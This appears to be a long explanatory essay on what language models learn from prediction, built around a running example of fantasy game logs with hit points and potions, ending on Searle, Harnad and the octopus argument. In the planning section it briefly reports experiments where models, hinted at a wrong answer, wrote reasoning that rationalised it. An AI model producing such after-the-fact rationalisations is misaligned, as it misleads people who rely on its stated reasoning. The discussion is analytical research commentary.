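Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this point, the causal hierarchy theorem. For every structural causal model, another model produces exactly the same associations but implies a different answer to some question about interventions. For almost every model, the answers about interventions also leave some answers about counterfactuals undetermined. If someone picked a causal model at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of getting an exception would be zero.

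Even the ogre log has a second causal explanation. A Dungeon Master could first decide, for the sake of the story, how many HP the ogre should have left, and then announce whatever damage gives that number. In every log, the new HP would still equal the old HP minus the damage, but announcing a different damage number wouldn't change the ogre's HP. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies cases like this, where two causal accounts fit the same history but imply different results for interventions.

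A model could therefore reach almost zero loss on the HP numbers, and really subtract, without having learned that damage causes HP to fall. This limits what the optimist can infer from low loss about the model's knowledge of the process. Training to reduce loss can select for a model that captures the pattern in the numbers, but not for the true causal account over another that predicts the same logs.

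The theorem is less of a problem for counterfactuals about the ogre. Bareinboim and colleagues give an exception in which one variable always copies another, so experiments settle the counterfactuals too. The hit-point mechanic is similar. Once experiments have shown that a given starting HP and damage always produce the same new HP, we also know how much HP an ogre with 42 HP would have had after a miss.

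*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much causal information can be missing from statistical associations. Even in simple causal models whose variables have only two values, the extra information needed to answer all questions about interventions can grow with the square of the number of variables. Unlimited observational data doesn't remove this gap. The result concerns the worst cases in particular families of models, so it doesn't show that the gap is this large for game logs.

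Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the hierarchy theorem does not rule out learning about causes from observation. Much of their field studies which extra assumptions make it possible. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed to analyse associations. For the potion, it would be enough to assume that the wounds came first and that nothing else influenced both the choice to drink and survival. A language model needs a source for such assumptions.

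### What dice and rulebooks add

Game logs contain more causal information than observational data usually does, because dice decide whether an arrow hits and how much damage it does, whatever the ogre's current HP. This is close to a randomised trial, in which researchers assign treatments by chance so that the patients' condition can't influence who gets which treatment. If nobody fudges the rolls, seeing an arrow do 9 damage to an ogre with 42 HP is as informative as making it do 9 damage. The same isn't true of the potion logs, because the players choose whether to drink.

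Writers can also state causes outright. A rulebook includes instructions to subtract damage from hit points, and a player may explain in a log that he drank the potion because he was nearly dead. That explanation is enough to cast doubt on the idea that the potion is cursed.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "loop hole" in the theorem. Its example is the effect of altitude on temperature. A researcher could infer the effect from measurements in different cities and mountain ranges, with suitable assumptions, while a language model can pick it up from a Wikipedia article. The paper describes learning from text with a meta structural causal model, whose variables are causal facts about another system. For hit points, such a variable might record whether the rulebook contains the statement that damage lowers HP. A language model that learns which causal statements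 usually follow which questions has learned an association, but one between causal facts.

"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and giving it as the answer minimises the training loss. Such a model would be a "causal parrot" that recites what people have already worked out. It would also pick up false causal claims from the same texts. To prove the conjecture, researchers would have to find the source of the causal facts in the training data and show that they are the best answers by the training loss, which the paper considers infeasible or extremely difficult.

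The conjecture is somewhat convincing for the potion. If thousands of texts say that healing potions save lives, a model could recommend the potion without learning anything from the survival figures, and might keep recommending one that the logs show is cursed. The conjecture is less convincing for the ogre, because "subtract damage from hit points" doesn't include the fact that 42 HP and 9 damage leave 33. A model that gets new combinations right, and adapts when someone states a house rule, is applying the statement as well as repeating it.

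Zečević and colleagues also suggest that learning from measurements is closer than reading an article to what people mean by "understanding". That contrast works better for altitude than for hit points, because mountains were colder towards the top before anyone wrote about it, whereas damage lowers an ogre's hit points because the game's designers wrote that rule.

### Tests of causal answers

In one test, Zečević and colleagues asked 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, and two other models of its time, Luminous and OPT, got 50% and 20%. A model that always answered "yes" would have got 75%. When the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, GPT-3 got every question right, though they note that a model may just imitate the reasoning in such examples.

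GPT-4 got all 20 questions right without examples, but an earlier version of them had been online before its training. A further set of 15 questions included six about invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-4 answered all six correctly, while GPT-3 got none right. No text could have stated what a Quab causes, so GPT-4 can't have recited the answers as known facts. It could have learned from other texts that causes form chains, but then it had learned a general pattern that it could apply to new things.

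Models have improved a great deal since these scores were recorded, although *The Causal Description Gap* still describes the results of recent causal reasoning benchmarks as uneven. The game-simulation tests by Świechowski and colleagues are also relevant, because the model simulating the game has to work out what follows from a given action. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high accuracy over single steps suggests that a model can answer many questions about interventions when it has the complete rules. The tests don't show whether it could discover the rules from logs.

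The potion figures could be used to test that. A researcher could give a model two versions of the 200 records, with an invented name for the potion. The first version would say that the fighters' condition was recorded before they drank, and the second that they drank at random and their condition was recorded afterwards. The model should estimate that if everyone drank, 75% would survive in the first version and 56% in the second. A model that always adjusts for the fighters' condition would get the second version wrong, and one that only compares overall survival rates would get the first wrong.

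### Learning from other people's experiments

According to Pearl, a system that only optimises some property of the observed data can't rise above association, whatever its training objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, quote this argument and reply that data can be passive without being purely observational. An experiment described in a scientific paper is still an experiment when someone else reads about it or a language model trains on the text. Lampinen and colleagues were also answering an earlier paper by Willig and others, which argued that language models only recite causal knowledge.

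Their main idea is that a system can learn by imitation how to experiment, and then use the method on something new. They trained a network on records of an expert working with systems of five variables. In each record, the expert changed every variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximize one chosen variable. The network only learned to imitate the expert's actions and never acted during training.

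In all the training systems, variable D had no effect on variable E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in systems where D was on the strongest path of influence to E. The network ran its own experiments, found the new connection and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert method better than four simpler strategies, including two that relied only on correlations.

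A model could also learn to experiment from logs of fights. Suppose many logs show players trying fire, cold and lightning on an unfamiliar monster and then continuing with whatever did the most damage. A model trained on these logs could learn to try each kind of attack on a monster it had never read about, and then pick whichever does the most damage. It could do this only if someone connected it to a game and let it see the results of its attacks. Lampinen and colleagues' network also had to experiment during testing, because observation alone wasn't enough.

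They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. It had to find out which property of an object (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward. The prompt contained four example games, in which the right property was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then experiment and choose correctly in games where the right property was the third, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

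This is good evidence against a strict reading of the parrot view, especially because Chinchilla was a base model. But the researchers had selected the example games for how well they worked on the two familiar properties, and each game allowed only a few experiments. The networks in the other tests dealt with small systems without feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues also expect models that learn by acting to develop more reliable causal strategies than models that learn only from records.

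### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems show what a system must have learned if it performs well enough. The first concerns an agent that makes a decision after observing part of its environment. The agent's regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible decision-maker. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if the agent's regret stays low across a large set of changes to the environment, someone could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as regret falls.

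For example, suppose that a model is given only whether a fighter drank the potion, and that the game's developers then make everyone drink. If the potion heals, 75% of the fighters will survive, and if it is cursed, 56% will. Even if the model is told about the change, it can't make the right prediction without information about which kind of potion it is. Predicting 56% when 75% survive increases the loss by about 0.12 bits per fighter. With enough changes of this kind, any causal error that affects the model's decisions will lead to regret.

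The theorem covers tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, and Richens and Everitt include ordinary prediction among them. So it could apply to a predictor of game logs, whose guesses don't alter the fight. But the predictor would have to do well after changes to every variable that matters for its score, and low loss on ordinary logs doesn't show that it would. Richens and Everitt add that training can reward causal knowledge without producing it if the data don't contain enough information to identify the causes.

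Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents that act on their environment to reach goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as drinking a potion, then crossing a bridge, then killing the ogre. The agent may fail somewhat more often than the best possible agent, by a proportion of at most *δ*. If *P* is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a certain next state, the theorem guarantees that an estimate of *P* extracted from the agent's choices will have an error of at most

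√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

To estimate the chance that an arrow hits, Richens and colleagues give the agent goals that it can reach in either of two incompatible ways. For instance, the agent might have to commit in advance either to hitting with at least seven of its next ten arrows or to hitting with at most six. A competent agent will choose the more likely outcome, so its choice shows whether the chance of a hit is above or below about 65%. If the true chance is 50% and the agent is as good as possible at goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate will be within 10 percentage points of the truth. At 201 steps, it will be within 5.

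The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that every state can lead to every other. A game in which dead ogres stay dead doesn't meet the last condition unless it restarts. The 2026 paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, which is closer to the situation of a player who doesn't know the ogre's HP.

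The 2025 theorem requires less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. Suppose a game displays the label "bloodied" whenever a creature has lost half its HP, and updates the label and the HP number together. An agent can reach its goals by knowing which pairs of label and number will follow each action. It doesn't need to know that the HP determines the label, and would find out only if someone changed one of them separately.

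Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about these probabilities. A language model differs from such an agent, even though its training scores one token at a time, because it gives probabilities directly and nobody has to infer them from its choices. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any sufficiently accurate approximation of how states and actions lead to new states. By that definition, a language model that reliably gives the ogre's next HP after any attack has a world model for that part of the game, and the theorem isn't needed to show it. The language model still has to be right about actions that rarely appear in the logs.

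*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. The paper also treats world modelling as a missing piece in current language-model agents, and trains models to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. These positions are compatible because the theorem applies only to agents that are already competent at long sequences of goals. Richens and colleagues claim only that an agent's choices encode a world model. They do not claim that the agent uses this model to plan, or make any deeper claim about what the agent knows.

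## The goals of characters, players and the model

Suppose the ogre is down to 3 HP and the knight is raising his sword again. A model could sensibly predict that the log will continue with "The ogre flees." This prediction depends on the ogre wanting to stay alive. The hit-point mechanic doesn't imply it, because a creature with 3 HP fights as well as one with 42.

Predicting what a creature will do from what it wants and recognizing what counts as winning are separate abilities. A model can have both without having a goal or being on anyone's side.

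### An ogre with 3 HP

Suppose 70% of ogres with 3 HP flee in the training logs and the rest fight on. A model gets the lowest average loss by giving "flees" a probability of 0.7. Its loss is then 0.51 bits when the ogre flees and 1.74 bits when it fights. Neither loss depends on who survives. If ogres usually won in the logs, the same training would produce a model that predicted that they would win.

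The ogre's wish to live still matters to the prediction, as we can see by changing the log. If the ogre's cub is asleep behind it, the ogre will probably stand and fight. If the creature is a skeleton under a wizard's command, it has no life to save by fleeing. If a rockfall has blocked the only way out, the ogre might surrender or beg for its life. The shortcut "creatures with low HP flee" works for the original log but fails in these three cases. A model that gets all four right is using something like a goal, but one it attributes to the ogre.

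Other people's goals also affect the log. The Dungeon Master decides what the ogre does, and may want it to escape so that it can return next week. The knight's player may want treasure, or may think it would be funny to hug the ogre.

Knowing what counts as winning is simpler than having a goal. A model might know that the knight's side wins if the ogre dies, and might judge correctly who is ahead, as a neutral commentator can. A system has a goal only if it chooses outputs because of where they lead, and changes them when they stop leading there. A model with the goal of saving the ogre would give "the ogre finds a hidden door" more probability than the logs justify. Pretraining penalises that bias. The bias also couldn't save the ogre during pretraining, because it could affect the story only once software draws tokens from the model and adds them to the text.

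### Models of the people who write

Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that inferring goals is part of predicting text well. It uses a standard picture of agency, in which an agent forms intentions from its beliefs about how the world is and its desires about how it should be. Writing a sentence is one way to act on an intention. A language model receives only the sentence, but the writer's beliefs and desires also influence the next sentence, so inferring them improves the prediction.

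Andreas claims that models of the time, while predicting text, sometimes formed approximate, partial representations of what the writer, or someone in the text, believes, wants and intends. He also claims that these representations affected the models' output as a writer's state of mind affects what they write.

A small experiment illustrates both claims. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each of the 10,000 articles had a single, unnamed author and contained ten statements. Andreas trained a recurrent network to predict this text. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B and 36% fitted only type O. A linear probe predicted the author's type from the activations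 at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for type A articles, 89% of its output was type A.

This network can write like any of the authors, but Andreas says it is clearly not an agent itself, because its articles may contradict each other. Game logs also mix the choices of different people. For example, one Dungeon Master might let wounded monsters escape, while another never does. A model that has processed two fights run by the second Dungeon Master should give "flees" a lower probability in that person's third fight.

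Andreas also collects evidence from real text. In an experiment by Radford and colleagues, a network learned to predict 82 million Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons indicated whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. The evidence about desires is weaker. On questions whose most common answer online is wrong, a model gave true answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. These results fit the idea that the model infers the writer's goals, but they also fit the simpler explanation that accurate text tends to follow accurate text. The researchers didn't examine the model's internal workings to determine which explanation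 was right.

A better test would use Andreas's distinction between beliefs and desires. Beliefs carry information about what the agent has observed, while desires affect how the agent acts but don't depend on those observations. Researchers could look for something in the activations that stays the same as the ogre's HP falls but differs between ogres who would run and ogres who would defend a cub. Copying it from a defending ogre's log to a fleeing ogre's should change "flees" to "fights".

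### The intentional stance

Andreas cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described a general strategy for predicting behaviour in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To take the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to do whatever furthers those wants. We can also predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up or its design, but only the intentional stance is practical against a chess computer. Hardly anyone could trace the program's calculations during a game, but any opponent can expect it to protect its queen. Dennett thought that a system we can predict reliably and widely in this way really has beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

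The stance usually works well on the ogre, but it has limits. In a computer game, a single line of code might make the ogre run to the nearest exit when its HP falls below 5. A player who assumes that the ogre wants to live will usually predict its behaviour correctly. But if the nearest exit leads into lava, the ogre will run into the lava, and the player would have made a better prediction by thinking about the code.

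The stance's implications for the language model are less clear. "The model wants the ogre to survive" is a poor hypothesis, since changing a few words in the log makes the same model predict the ogre's death. "The model wants to predict accurately" is a better hypothesis, but it adds little to a description of the training. Taken literally, it also implies that a model that wants low loss for its own sake might steer the stories it writes towards dull, predictable events, behaviour that pretraining never rewards.

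Some philosophers reject Dennett's standard. Block's lookup machine would be as easy to predict from the intentional stance as a sensible person, but Block denies that it is intelligent. Anyone who agrees with Block will want to know how a model produces its outputs before saying that it has a goal.

### Good predictions of bad chess

Karvonen's chess network, which learned only to predict records of human games, illustrates the difference between predicting moves and winning. It won 69.6% of ordinary games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, its win rate dropped to 16.7%.

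Karvonen suggests that the drop occurred because the network was predicting poor play, though a sceptic could take it as proof that the network had learned only familiar patterns. People who make 20 senseless moves are probably poor players, so a good predictor should predict more poor moves. The probe for skill classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Karvonen's explanation would also account for why adding the "high skill" direction to the activations helped so much in these games, restoring half of what the network had lost. Subtracting the direction in ordinary games cut the win rate to 11.9%, though more than 98% of the moves were still legal.

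The weights were the same in all these games. With the direction subtracted, the network still contained what it needed to win most of the time, but it lost. In a blog post on the work, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen describes the difference as "trying" to win versus imitating a weak player. Karvonen's quotation marks around "trying" are needed because even at its best the network is predicting the moves of people who were trying to win. Yudkowsky's argument about predictors applies here because predicting a strong player requires much of the player's skill, though it doesn't require the player's wish to win.

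The blog post does not explain the other half of the loss. The network may really be worse in unfamiliar positions, or adding one direction may be too crude a way to bring out its ability.

If a log shows a knight at 4 hit points who has already ignored three healing potions, a base model may well predict that he will ignore a fourth, even if it has learned what potions are for. Someone who wanted advice might mistake that prediction for ignorance. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* makes this point about GPT-3, which critics mocked for giving earnest answers to nonsense questions. GPT-3 could identify the nonsense when a prompt told it to answer such questions with "yo be real". To test what a base model has learned about winning, a tester should therefore give it a log in which the players are good.

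### Planning a word in advance

None of this rules out goals on a smaller scale, within the text that a model is writing. In 2025, Anthropic published evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. (A feature is a component of the activations that responds to one concept.) The researchers had guessed that the model would look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". They also inserted a word of their choice at the line break in 25 other poems, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

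Training on prediction alone can reward a little planning. In a LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the study's contributors gives the example of a question about what to call someone who studies the stars. To predict that the answer begins with "An" rather than "A", a model has to have "astronomer" ready one word early.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) test this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word and affects the words before it. One of their tasks is similar to the ogre log. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the next word should be "is", and to determine that, the model must first compute that one dog remains. Of the Qwen-3 models they tested, those with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction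 but wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

In the "a" or "an" task, the two smallest models always produced "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Removing the features for the planned word made models worse at "an", and strengthening them corrected many errors. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", presumably because a model can get the more common word right without planning.

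Rhymes gave weaker results. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words had. The models mostly wrote the second line without planning the rhyme, then used the first line's ending when they reached the rhyming word.

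In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a similar gap across three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because these models kept getting the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Most of the models therefore carried information at the line break that they barely used, and a researcher relying on probes alone would have mistaken it for a plan.

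For an example other than rhyme, *What's the plan?* (2026) points to experiments in which researchers hinted at a wrong answer and models wrote out reasoning that led to it. To rationalise an answer, a model must in some sense have the answer before it starts reasoning.

A planned rhyme is a modest goal, and it may even be one that the model attributes to the poet. Poets plan their rhymes, so predicting a poem well involves inferring the poet's plan. Similarly, a Dungeon Master who has decided that the ogre will escape might mention a river two sentences before the ogre jumps into it, and a model that infers this plan can better predict the mention of the river. When the same model writes the story, it also has to carry out the plan, which makes it harder to distinguish representing somebody's goal from having one. But the plan lasts only a sentence or two, and the model would form a different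 plan if the first line were different.

### How much planning fits into one prediction

A network computes each prediction in a single run through its layers, called a forward pass. In a LessWrong dialogue from when GPT-4 was among the strongest models, habryka and dxu discuss whether anything like a search for the best plan can happen within one forward pass. dxu proposes that a system represents a goal when specifying the outcome is simpler than specifying all the acceptable routes to it. In noughts and crosses, a few rules of thumb about each move are enough for perfect play. As tasks get longer, the possible routes multiply, and dxu expects reasoning from the outcome to work better than rules of thumb.

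The ogre's escape can be described as a rule about the route, "run for the door at 3 HP", or as an outcome, "be alive tomorrow". The second description also covers the rockfall.

habryka doubts that much of this reasoning can happen in one pass, since most kinds of search repeat a step many times and each layer runs only once. Almost all of the training also goes into the next token and very little into whole answers. On this view a model may have a huge number of goals in dxu's sense, but only about things that affect the next token. dxu replies with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. In one pass its network gives probabilities for the immediate next move only. But it learned to imitate the results of a search that looked many moves ahead, so dxu expects its internal computation to look ahead as well.

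Both of them seem partly right. When Claude writes a rhyme, it forms a plan within a forward pass that reaches beyond the next token, which counts against the narrowest reading of habryka's position. But the plan's range is short, and most open models don't use one at all, which supports his doubts about training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest this is because the real text supplies the next word in pretraining even when the model has planned badly, so a model that predicts "a" where "an" belongs never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model does have to continue from its own output, and they expect this to put more pressure on models to plan. A chatbot can also get around the limit on a single pass by writing its plan down and continuing from it.

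### Scoring points without the words

Playing a game tests goals more directly, because the player's choices determine what happens next. But a high score doesn't show that the player knows what the game is about. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) trained an agent on 12 text adventures by reinforcement learning. The agent played each game repeatedly and learned to estimate how many points each action would eventually bring. In one version, the researchers replaced each description and each action with an arbitrary code. "Open trap" became "0x16bb", and the codes for two nearly identical sentences had nothing in common.

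The agent with the codes averaged 25% of the available points, compared with 21% for the agent with the real text. In *Zork I*, an adventure about collecting treasure underground, the agent with the codes scored slightly lower, with 35.5 points out of 350 compared with 39.4. The games ran identically each time and gave the agent a list of valid actions, so it could memorise which sequences of codes earned points. When the researchers varied the random events, both agents averaged about 17%.

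This agent is almost the reverse of the chess network. It selects actions for the points they bring, which is a goal in a weak sense, but it has no information about what a sword or a wound is. If the code for "drink potion" earned points after the code for "you are badly hurt", it would learn to drink. When Yao and colleagues moved their agents from *Zork I* to *Zork III*, the learned part of the coded version was of no use. A version trained to reconstruct its actions from the text scored about three times as much. The experiment is a reason to be careful with game scores, but it isn't evidence about language models, because the agents weren't next-token predictors.

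### Chatbots in Zork

*Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (Tsai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on *Zork I*, with a person passing messages between the two. ChatGPT could state from the start that a player should collect treasures and solve puzzles. But when the researchers took it through the first 70 steps of a correct solution and asked at each one what the next goal should be, only 17 of its answers were good. Mostly it named the next action, such as examining a sword. After climbing down a cliff, it proposed climbing straight back up. It also had a poor grasp of the map. It correctly answered 75% of questions about single moves it had been shown, but only 10% of questions that combined two moves in directions it hadn't been shown.

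So ChatGPT could identify what counted as winning but couldn't use that to choose a goal in a particular room. These results are old, but Gerrits found some of the same weaknesses in *Playing With AI*, a study from early 2026. Gerrits ran *Zork I* 40 times with versions of ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, allowing up to 500 moves. On average the models earned less than 10% of the 350 points, and the best, Opus 4.5, earned about 75.

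Half of the test used a short prompt, and the other half explained the commands and the aim of putting treasures in the trophy case. Neither the explanation nor settings that let a model reason for longer made a difference. ChatGPT kept going back to a mailbox it had already emptied, and only Claude ever gave up when it was going in circles. Gerrits concludes that the models can't monitor their own thinking. The study had no human players for comparison, though, and *Zork I* is hard. It does show fairly clearly that the models didn't fail for lack of instructions on how to win. They failed to notice when a line of action was getting them nowhere, and a system needs to notice this to pursue a goal for hundreds of moves. Gerrits did not test the stronger models that came out later in 2026.

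### Pokémon and games without instructions

With more support, models have finished much longer games. In *Pokémon Blue*, the player trains creatures that fight, and each of them has hit points. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, describes how Joel Zhang, an independent developer, connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to the game in March 2025, and how it completed the game on 2 May after 813 hours. Zhang changed the setup during this run as the model ran into difficulties. A second run with a fixed setup took 406.5 hours, but it also used a newer version of the model, so the improvement has at least two possible causes.

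Finishing a game shows that a system can keep working towards an end through many thousands of choices, but not how well those choices serve that end. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measures how quickly models progress, and in *Pokémon Blue* it counts the frames the game displays before the player earns the first badge. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. Kimi K3 never reached the badge. The human record is about 40,435 frames, which is 11 minutes at the game's roughly 60 frames a second, compared with about 45 minutes for Opus 5. The record is a harsh comparison because speedrunners practise one route for years.

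*Pokémon* and *Zork* are famous, so a model may have learned their aims, and even parts of their solutions, from its training text. It can't rely on such knowledge in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, and players must work out both the rules and the aim by trying things. According to the foundation, the best score on comparable terms rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. This rise strongly suggests that language models can pursue aims that nobody has described to them.

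We can learn much less from these tests about next-token prediction, because all the chatbots in them had been through post-training, which for many current models includes reinforcement learning on long tasks. Often they also had software that stored notes for them or gave them tools. If Opus 5 heals a creature that is down to 3 HP, the cause may be the guides and game records in its pretraining text, rewards for finishing tasks, or a reminder from the software. Running the base version of the same model in the same setup would help to separate these causes, though a base model might need a prompt that looks like the record of a good player's game. Karvonen's chess network had no post-training and no tools. It beat a weak chess program most of the time by predicting the moves of people who wanted to win, but it no longer won most games when the opening moves suggested that its player was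 bad at chess.

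## Whether "HP" means anything to the model

A language model could complete every log correctly, track the ogre's HP through a long fight and pick good moves for the knight. Several philosophers and linguists have argued that a system might do all this without "HP", "ogre" or "33" meaning anything to it. On their view, only the people who read the output give it meaning.

They disagree about what the system is missing. For most words the disagreement hardly matters, because a model trained only on text lacks everything they say is missing. It does matter for "HP", because hit points are an unusual kind of thing for a word to refer to.

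### A fight log in Chinese

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) replied to claims about a Yale program that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story never said so. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story.

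Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. By following the rules, he can match Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, going only by their shapes. He becomes so good at this that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. His argument then has four steps:

1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to their shapes.
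2. A person can carry out the same program by hand, and give the same answers, without understanding a word of Chinese.
3. The computer has nothing that the person in the room lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

If the story is the ogre log, Searle hands back the Chinese for 33 without knowing that the text is about an ogre, or even that he has written a number.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing described a similar arrangement in 1948, in which a person carries out on paper a chess program that Turing had written in English. The person could write "N-KB3" without knowing that chess exists. Here it is harder to deny that something in the room plays chess, since the moves are legal and may even win. By Levesque's argument about adding, a person who works through the ogre log this way is subtracting,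 but doesn't know that the numbers are an ogre's hit points.

The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, and that he is only one part of it, along with the rules and his notes. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy objected in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the person Mr. Hyde and the process in his head Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy wrote that everyone agrees Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but that Jekyll does if he meets certain other conditions for understanding.

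Searle replied that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese part knows more than that, so Searle seems to beg the question here, as he accuses his critics of doing. The philosopher David Cole made a related point by imagining a brain in which every neuron is conscious. The neurons might think only in Chinese and still jointly produce a person who understands only English, so what the parts understand is a poor guide to what the whole understands.

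The size of a language model makes intuitions about the room even less reliable. To compute one token of an 8-billion-parameter model by hand, Searle would need roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions. At one per second without a break, he would take about 500 years to produce the 33. This weakens the inference from "the person doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands", though it doesn't show that the system understands anything.

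### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares a symbol-manipulating computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner can look up one string of symbols, then the symbols in its definition, and go on for ever without finding out what any of them stands for. In steps:

1. The shape of a symbol is arbitrary, so it doesn't show what the symbol stands for.
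2. A definition connects a symbol only to other symbols.
3. So if a system has only symbols and definitions, any meaning must come from outside, from people who interpret them.

Grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for, and not every word needs its own. Looking up the words in a definition leads to more definitions, but *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that this regress stops once a learner knows enough of the defining words by other means, almost certainly by being able to pick out the things they refer to. Ogres don't exist, so people have to learn the word "ogre" from a description, which they can do if they can recognise a giant and a man-eating animal.

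Harnad thought a machine could solve the problem. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, he proposed grounding a basic set of symbols in the ability to tell sensory inputs apart and identify them. Neural networks would connect names to things, and a symbolic system would combine the basic symbols to build the rest.

A language model does not necessarily escape the problem by being a neural network. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad criticised only symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules, while Searle's argument also covers neural networks. The networks in Harnad's solution work from sensory input, which a model trained only on text lacks. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accordingly still describes text as ungrounded.

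*Meaning and understanding in large language models* replies that other symbols may be enough to ground meanings. As a claim about every word, this still needs an answer to the dictionary argument. It is easier to accept for number words than for a word like "arrow", whose meaning doesn't seem to come from other symbols alone. "Seven" may get its meaning from coming after six and before eight, and from the results of adding or subtracting it.

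### An octopus on the cable

The argument aimed most directly at language models comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They call any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, form. Meaning connects form to something outside language. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of things speakers intend to communicate, then meaning is a relation

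*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

which contains every pair (*e*, *i*) such that a speaker can use *e* to communicate *i*. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. Their argument is then short:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. The training data of a pure language model contain only form.
3. Form alone doesn't show what it is related to.
4. So the model can't learn meaning, however much data it gets.

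They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it detects statistical patterns so well that it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

This works while A chats about her day. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

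An obvious objection is that the octopus overhears only two people, while a language model trains on survival guides and much else. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people constantly find new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. Their reply assumes that the octopus can only memorise, and the arithmetic circuits that Nikankin and colleagues examined are evidence against this assumption.

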